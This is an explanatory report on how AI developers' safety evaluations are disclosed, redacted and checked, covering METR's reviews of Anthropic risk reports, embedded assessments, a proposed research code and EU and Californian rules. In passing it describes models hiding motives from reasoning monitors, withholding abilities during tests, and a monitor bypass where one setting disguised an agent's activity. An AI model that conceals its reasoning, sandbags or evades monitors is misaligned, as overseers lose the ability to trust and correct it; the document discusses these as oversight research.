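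The listed contents don't include a random string. The omission probably does little harm, since nobody is likely to guess a detailed technical description word for word, but adding one would take almost no effort.

The ledger defends well against the 32-answers cheat because Anthropic never removes a hash. If it withdraws a finding, the entry stays on the list with a label, so readers can see how often Anthropic committed to something and later dropped it. According to VulnCheck, it had withdrawn 419 entries by November, about 6% of the ledger. Anthropic withdraws some entries only because an edit to the record produced a new hash, and others because it retracted the finding or the flaw was already known.

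The ledger's dates are less useful. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger was not updated between its launch on 22 May and late August, when Anthropic added a large batch. An entry dated 1 June might have first appeared in August, and an outsider can be sure only of the later date.

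The date a hash was published matters when it is unclear who found a flaw first. Garrity counted 18 published flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. A hash published before the fix would prove that Anthropic already had the finding, which a date from its own files can't do. Anthropic could settle such questions by sending each day's hashes to an outside time-stamping service.

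Commitments work well for software flaws because these usually become safe to reveal eventually. If an evaluator can never reveal a document, such as a scoring guide for questions about weapons, someone with permission has to read it on the public's behalf.

### METR's first review of a redacted report

In 2025, METR checked the claims in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic defines sabotage as autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk of sabotage from Anthropic's models at the time was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with some passages removed, together with an internal review and METR's review.

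METR read the report with and without the redactions. It also saw a draft of the internal review, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. Anthropic filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability.

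METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the redactions on four points:

- how much Anthropic removed, and of what kind;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public;
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's;
- whether anything removed affected METR's disagreements with the report.

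Anthropic had removed fairly little, mostly technical details about how it trains models and filters their data, and had marked each gap in the text. It said the redactions were meant to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets, and METR agreed that the passages fit those reasons. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these details but asked for a summary of them, and the final report included a partial one.

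METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for admitting to bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, which would mislead anyone monitoring its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. Over the whole process, the number of problems listed in METR's review fell from 23 to 12. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that the model couldn't hide its motives, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

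A hash would have proved that the full report existed on a certain day, but it could not have shown readers of the redacted version whether the missing passages would change their minds, which is mainly what they want to know.

### Evidence that never reached the report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing the redacted material would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Its minor complaints were that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security and that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

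The review also shows that checking redactions can't catch what a developer leaves out of a report entirely, because there is no blacked-out passage for readers to notice and ask about. Anthropic told METR various things in private messages that were never in the report, and METR didn't assess whether they should have been. For example, Anthropic had tested how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

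The problem was greater in a third report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low. The report had no redactions to check, but much of its evidence was private. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none believed it met the threshold.

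Five of the 16 had originally answered otherwise, with three thinking it likely and two thinking it already possible. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that this summary was inaccurate. One of the five never directly answered the question again, so the number who put the chance below 50% after the follow-up was 15. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

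METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed people hard. But Anthropic chose whom to ask again after seeing the answers, which is the kind of choice pre-registration is meant to prevent. Some of the 11 people who gave reassuring answers may also have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic didn't ask them to reconsider. A rule set in advance to follow up with everyone or nobody would have treated both groups alike.

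The survey also couldn't distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 40% from one who thought it was zero, however carefully the answers were counted. Both would have ticked "<50% chance", the most reassuring answer available. METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use.

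Anthropic had published the first round of answers in its system card, so a careful reader could have learned about the five people who disagreed. But only someone who had seen the private follow-up could have found the missing answer.

### How much a reviewer can see

To judge a reviewer's verdict, readers need to know what the reviewer had access to. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a standard way to describe this. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, then combines the first two into three levels.

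| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to different words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
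| AL3 | "White-box": the evaluator sees all the internal workings and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels correspond to the three standards the Code mentions: best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes.

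The levels are most useful for interpreting reassuring results. If an evaluator at AL1 finds no dangerous ability, the model may have the ability but refuse to show it. An evaluator at AL3 can try to train the refusals away. Readers also need to know how many days the evaluator had. Some outside evaluators get more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

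A high level of access doesn't guarantee that the information an evaluator receives is correct. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR its private estimates of the computing power behind its models, and METR had no direct way to verify them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can check more for themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give independent evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as their own safety researchers have, usually in the developers' offices.

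METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about and so could not have disclosed in a document. In one case, changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from a different source, so the monitor ignored it.

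A second assessment, at OpenAI, was more limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days there investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues describe four ways to publish what embedded evaluators find.

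| What the public gets | What readers can judge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, including whether an assessment took place |
| A statement with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates | That outsiders looked at something |
| A summary of the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | How serious the problems are, and whether the developer promises to fix them |
| A detailed report that adds the methods, evidence and reasoning | Whether the evidence supports the findings, apart from any redactions |

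With either kind of report, the developer would get a limited time to point out errors and ask for redactions, while the evaluator kept control of the text. The developer could remove material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

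The agreement might also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of all the findings, as long as the purpose and dates of the assessment become public. This could persuade a nervous developer to take part. But Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months and a guarantee that developers can't block the findings.

An exit clause is still much better than letting developers leave in secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of that information. Suppose developers host ten assessments, three find serious problems, and the developers suppress those three. If the dates are public, readers see ten assessments but only seven reports, and can guess why three are missing.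 Readers would see only seven assessments, all with fairly good results, if developers could leave silently, and would have no reason to suspect anything.

A broad right to redact can give a company almost as much power as an exit clause. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. METR also let the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report redact or anonymise their own information, and disclosed these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

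### Whether readers can trust the reviewer

Outside reviewers depend on developers for nearly everything they see. In 2025 METR wanted to compare Anthropic's checklist answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact other staff privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. An interview like this might expose a careless answer but probably not deliberate deception by the company.

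Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before it came out. In the two 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication, a power that METR wants to remove. The veto seems to have done little damage. METR reworded one minor point in the review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report to reveal less about training, and it strongly criticised Anthropic's evidence in both reviews. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared.

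Subtler influence is harder to rule out. A reviewer that hopes to be invited back may soften a criticism before anyone at the company reads it, and no outsider could detect the change. METR's willingness to call the evidence inadequate is reassuring, but criticising a developer's reasoning while agreeing with its conclusion is easier than saying that its model is unsafe.

The reviewer's own report may also have gaps. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a member of its staff, listed what METR had left out, including details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions or tone. That is probably true, but readers have to trust METR on this, just as they rely on METR to judge what developers leave out.

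A second reviewer could reduce this dependence, especially if someone other than the developer chose them, but a reviewer who reads the same documents will be misled by the same false statement. The developer could also give the two reviewers different versions. To help prevent this, it could publish a hash of every file it gives the first reviewer, so that a later reviewer or an investigator could check that they had received the same files. Evaluators could also leave a copy of their notes with a third party, so that the developer couldn't alter or destroy the only record of what they saw.

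## Who decides, and what makes the norms bind

METR could judge Anthropic's redactions because Anthropic had let it read the missing passages. More often, a developer decides alone what to withhold. A developer allowed to withhold findings for safety can also use that permission to protect its profits or reputation.

### Commercial reasons for withholding

In spring 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the company wanted to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look worse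 than their rivals.

The company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily reports that DeepMind didn't want to appear "hostile", which has nothing to do with concern about misuse. An outsider might still mistake the silence for responsible disclosure.

DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The scientists were anonymous, and some had left the company unhappy. They were describing research papers in general, and none identified a safety evaluation that DeepMind had suppressed. But their accounts show that a large developer had a review process it could have used to suppress one.

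Google also published safety information late that spring. At an international summit in 2024, it had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later. The promise gave nobody the power to insist on an earlier date, though the delay doesn't prove a bad motive.

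### A committee for each decision to withhold

Navaie's code of research practice, which contains the disclosure ladder, also requires a committee to decide whether anything may be withheld. The committee has at least three members: the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but important safety claims still need a named external reviewer.

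The members complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the harm is, and how large it would be;
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk;
- which level of the disclosure ladder applies;
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the kinds of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and who signed. Outsiders can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the restriction has continued past its review date. If they do, a new committee conducts a second review. At least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision.

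This procedure would have made some of the reported DeepMind decisions awkward to defend. A manager who wants to block a paper because it makes Gemini look weak would have no honest answer when asked who could misuse it, and would also have to find an outsider willing to sign.

The committee is less independent than it appears, however. The lead researcher has a seat, and Navaie doesn't say who appoints the other members or how they vote. Only two of the three members of an appeal committee must be new, so the researcher who wanted the restriction could sit on it again. The ladder also lets researchers withhold material for commercial reasons, but the form's questions cover only misuse, so a company with a real trade secret would be tempted to describe it as a hazard.

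The committee also meets only when somebody wants to withhold something, so a researcher who carelessly publishes a working attack never has to consult it. The board that oversaw the Massachusetts laboratory trial covered this risk better, because the researchers needed its permission to publish.

### Claim tiers and hollow compliance

Navaie sorts claims into four tiers so that a student testing an early idea doesn't need the same paperwork as a company about to release a powerful model.

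| Tier | Kind of claim | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Early ideas and hypotheses | Label conjecture as conjecture, list the main uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1 | Experimental findings meant to steer research | Pre-register or write an analysis plan, report null results, supply what others need to repeat the work |
| T2 | Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures | Get an independent replication or hostile test, publish a red-team report, follow the disclosure ladder, audit the uncertainties |
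| T3 | Claims used to justify releasing a model or a decision about governing AI | Follow all eight principles of the code, apart from documented exceptions for information hazards |

At T3, a standing body that keeps minutes replaces the temporary committee, and its chair attests that the members completed the form in good faith.

Researchers could satisfy all this on paper while changing nothing about their work. Navaie proposes seven measures to make that riskier:

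- Journals, conferences and funders check randomly chosen projects against the materials their researchers promised.
- A third party verifies a fixed share of T2 and T3 claims, chosen by lottery.
- Researchers publish hashes of their main files.
- Anyone can report an error publicly, and the researchers state how they will handle corrections.
- The log of restrictions is public.
- Every red-team report includes the threat considered, the limits on the attackers, the criteria for success and a public summary.
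- Researchers disclose any privileged access that someone repeating the study wouldn't have.

The lottery's effect depends on how many claims it covers. If each claim has a 10% chance of selection and verification always exposes a hollow one, a laboratory with three hollow claims has about a 27% chance of being exposed (1 − 0.9³). That might deter a university group that depends on its reputation, but a company racing to launch a product might accept the risk.

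Navaie argues that the lottery also stops laboratories from placing their strongest claims in a lower tier to avoid verification. This doesn't follow, because the lottery covers only T2 and T3, so a laboratory that successfully presents a safety claim as an ordinary research finding avoids the draw. Someone other than the researchers would need to assign the tier, and the code doesn't specify who.

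### The evidence for the code

The code is one author's proposal and has little evidence behind it. Navaie registered a study in which two people would code each of at least 30 alignment papers, but has so far published only the pilot, in which one person coded ten papers and found no independent verification in any of them.

Four of the ten papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, one met the standard for transparency, and one met the standard for complete reporting. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, though the bar for this was deliberately low. None had been independently verified, but with only ten papers, the 95% interval for the rate of independent verification still runs up to about 28%. The pilot therefore supports the claim that independent verification isn't the norm, but it is too small to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in four.

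In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers on each of the code's principles, giving 0 if a practice was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if the paper met the standard. The papers were chosen for variety, not at random. A second person scored three of them, and the two agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. The weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.79. This agreement is encouraging, but three papers are far too few to show that others could use the scheme reliably.

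The audit's text also does not match its results. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages were between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. Full reporting, which includes publishing failures and disclosing conflicts of interest, did average zero in every group, so the lack of it may be the more urgent problem.

Neither exercise tested whether the code makes research more reliable. Testing this would take a trial in which a journal, funder or laboratory adopted the code for some projects and compared them with others. Navaie proposes such a trial and accepts that, until someone runs it, the code is a detailed proposal with unproven benefits.

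### Journals, funders and contracts

A code can bind researchers only if somebody controls something they want. Academics want to publish, so Navaie suggests that conferences and journals require replication materials, hostile tests and a list of uncertainties before they accept a T2 or T3 paper. Medical journals used their control over publication to spread CONSORT, guidelines for reporting clinical trials. NeurIPS showed in 2020 that an AI conference could reject papers on ethical grounds.

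The threat of having a paper rejected has much less effect on a developer, which can post a safety report on its own website on launch day. A conference can reject the later paper, but by then the public is already using the model. Also, peer reviewers are unpaid and short of time, and may check that a registration exists without comparing it with the results.

Funders can pay for the checking as well as demand it. Navaie recommends that they spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. A funder with a safety research budget of $20 million a year could pay for 10 to 20 attempts if each cost $100,000. The main obstacle would be access, since an outside team can't repeat a test on an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

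A contract between a developer and an evaluator can solve the access problem and set specific terms, such as the date of the plan, the questions the report must answer and the developer's right to redact. However, the developer may refuse to sign, or insist on a veto like the one Anthropic had over METR's 2026 reviews. Large customers have more bargaining power than evaluators. A government that buys AI could require registered evaluations from every bidder, which would give developers a commercial reason to run them.

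### What European and Californian rules require

The law can bind developers that ignore journals and don't need grants. The most relevant rules are in the European Union and California, and neither set requires pre-registration.

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them, and developers may demonstrate compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information or ordering a recall. The Commission's *GPAI code of practice* notes that the Code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. The chapter's drafters said in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed between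 5 and 15.

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). Its main publication duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

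| Question | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What must a developer publish? | Summaries of its safety framework and of its reports on each model, where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Its safety framework, and with each new model a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| What may it remove? | Details that would weaken its safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |
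| Must it explain what it removed? | The Code doesn't ask for this | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows; it must also keep the original for five years |
| What if it changes its framework? | It records how and why, with a version number and date | It publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days |

SB 53 is stronger than the EU Code on redaction because readers learn that something is missing and roughly why. But it doesn't provide for anyone to routinely compare the redacted and original versions, as METR did for Anthropic. The five-year rule mainly preserves evidence for a later investigation. Under the EU Code, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, receives much more information than the public and must keep it confidential. Officials can check a developer's claims, but outside researchers have to trust that they did.

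SB 53 also turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A developer must publish its report by the time it releases the model, so a three-week delay like Google's would now break the law if the model was large enough. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

A summary of results can still be selective. A developer that ran ten versions of a test could accurately summarise only the most favourable one, unless its framework committed it to a particular version. The 30-day rule also does not require a developer to announce a changed threshold before using it. The developer could relax the threshold, release the model the next day and explain the change almost a month later.

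The penalties are small for companies of this size. Each violation carries a fine of at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers, and only the state's attorney general can sue. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a federal agency might be able to keep something secret that California would otherwise make public.

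Employees may be the only people who know that a published summary left something out. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but this protection covers only staff whose job is to handle critical safety risks. This part of the law doesn't mention reports to journalists. If a covered employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

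A dispute at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three dismissed employees say the company punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Both sides could be describing the same act, since warning others about an unpublished safety problem may require revealing confidential information.

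### How companies' frameworks scored

Californian law penalises a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so the law's effect depends heavily on what the framework promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

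The risk governance score covered transparency to outsiders, decision-making, audits, board oversight and the company's attitude to risk. The median was 20%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so commitments could clearly have been much stronger. Seven companies scored zero for internal audits. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, and often left unclear who had the final say.

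These scores measure written commitments, and a company may share more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for an industry this young. More worryingly, they found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify such changes. But it also penalises them for breaking their frameworks, which gives them a reason to make vague promises that are very hard to break, such as sharing results "as appropriate".

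### Secret rules for government testing

Governments can also keep their decisions secret. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

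Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July.

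Some of this secrecy may be justified. A description of how officials test for hacking skills could help a developer train its model to pass, and a list of the government's "trusted partners" could help spies choose targets. Protect Democracy also requested a statement of the framework's legal authority, which seems harder for an attacker to use.

Protect Democracy had to go to court to make the government list each withheld record and the legal exemption it was claiming. Like the log in Navaie's procedure, the list gives outsiders something specific to challenge, in this case before a judge.

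Without the rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat developers alike. In June 2026, before the framework existed, the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Anthropic turned them off for everyone. Sherwood News reports that officials cited national security but gave few details. Anthropic said it had received "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak and that the same technique might affect other companies' models. The government may have had good reason to act quickly, but the public couldn't judge whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous than rival models. Anthropic would also have needed the details to fix the weakness.

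### The first-mover problem

A developer that wants to publish all its safety results may hesitate if other developers don't do the same. Registration and outside checks take time, and competitors can use its unflattering results in their sales material. In the invented example below, developers A and B each choose whether to publish all their safety results or only the favourable ones. The figures are yearly profits in millions of dollars.

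| | B publishes everything | B publishes selectively |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes everything** | A earns 12, B earns 12 | A earns 6, B earns 14 |
| **A publishes selectively** | A earns 14, B earns 6 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

If B publishes everything, A earns 14 by publishing selectively and 12 by publishing everything. If B publishes selectively, A earns 10 by doing the same and 6 by publishing everything. A therefore does better by publishing selectively whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 10, although each would have earned 12 if both had published everything.

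An expected penalty of more than $4 million for selective publication would make openness the better choice for each developer, whatever the other did. With an expected penalty between $2 million and $4 million, each would be open only if it expected the other to be, so a credible joint commitment could be enough. If regulators detected only one case in four, the fine would have to exceed $16 million to bring the expected penalty above $4 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would fall well short unless prosecutors could prove many violations or the bad publicity cost much more than the fine. A government contract worth more than $4 million, open only to developers that published everything, would work as well as the penalty.

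Real developers don't always face these incentives. Anthropic let METR publish reviews that criticised its evidence, and OpenAI published forecasts that had failed their registered test. Both companies may have gained trust by doing so, or may have wanted to satisfy their own staff. Lodging a plan privately takes little effort and reveals nothing to competitors. The first-mover problem is most serious for unflattering comparisons and hostile replications, which are also the results outsiders most need to see.

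Navaie would begin with conferences and funders, because regulation takes too long. That order makes sense for universities. For the largest developers, laws and government purchasing are more promising despite the delay, since these companies don't need a conference's approval or a grant.

### The cost for small teams

Paperwork takes up a larger share of a small team's time. Suppose registration, replication materials and a review committee take 15 working days for each study. This adds 25% to the work of one researcher who spends 60 days on a study, but only 1.25% to the work of a company team of 20 people who each spend 60 days. The lone researcher must also find two outsiders willing to put their names to any decision to withhold findings, while a company may already know suitable people.

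Navaie recognises that the code could give established institutions an advantage over everyone else. The proposed remedies include grants and bounties for replication, shared testing software, free computing time, and journal staff who help authors prepare their materials. If funders don't provide these, a strict rule could reduce the number of independent evaluations, and the public would depend even more on developers' own tests.

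The tiers only partly reduce the burden. A claim's tier can depend on how others use it, which the author may not foresee. If an independent researcher reports that a chatbot's safeguards fail and a regulator relies on the report to restrict the chatbot, the finding has justified a governance decision and might belong in T3. The developer's claim that its safeguards work would be in the same tier, although the developer has far more money, staff and access to the model. Under a fairer rule, the researcher would only have to provide enough detail for others to reproduce the failure, and the full set of duties would fall on whoever claims the model is safe.
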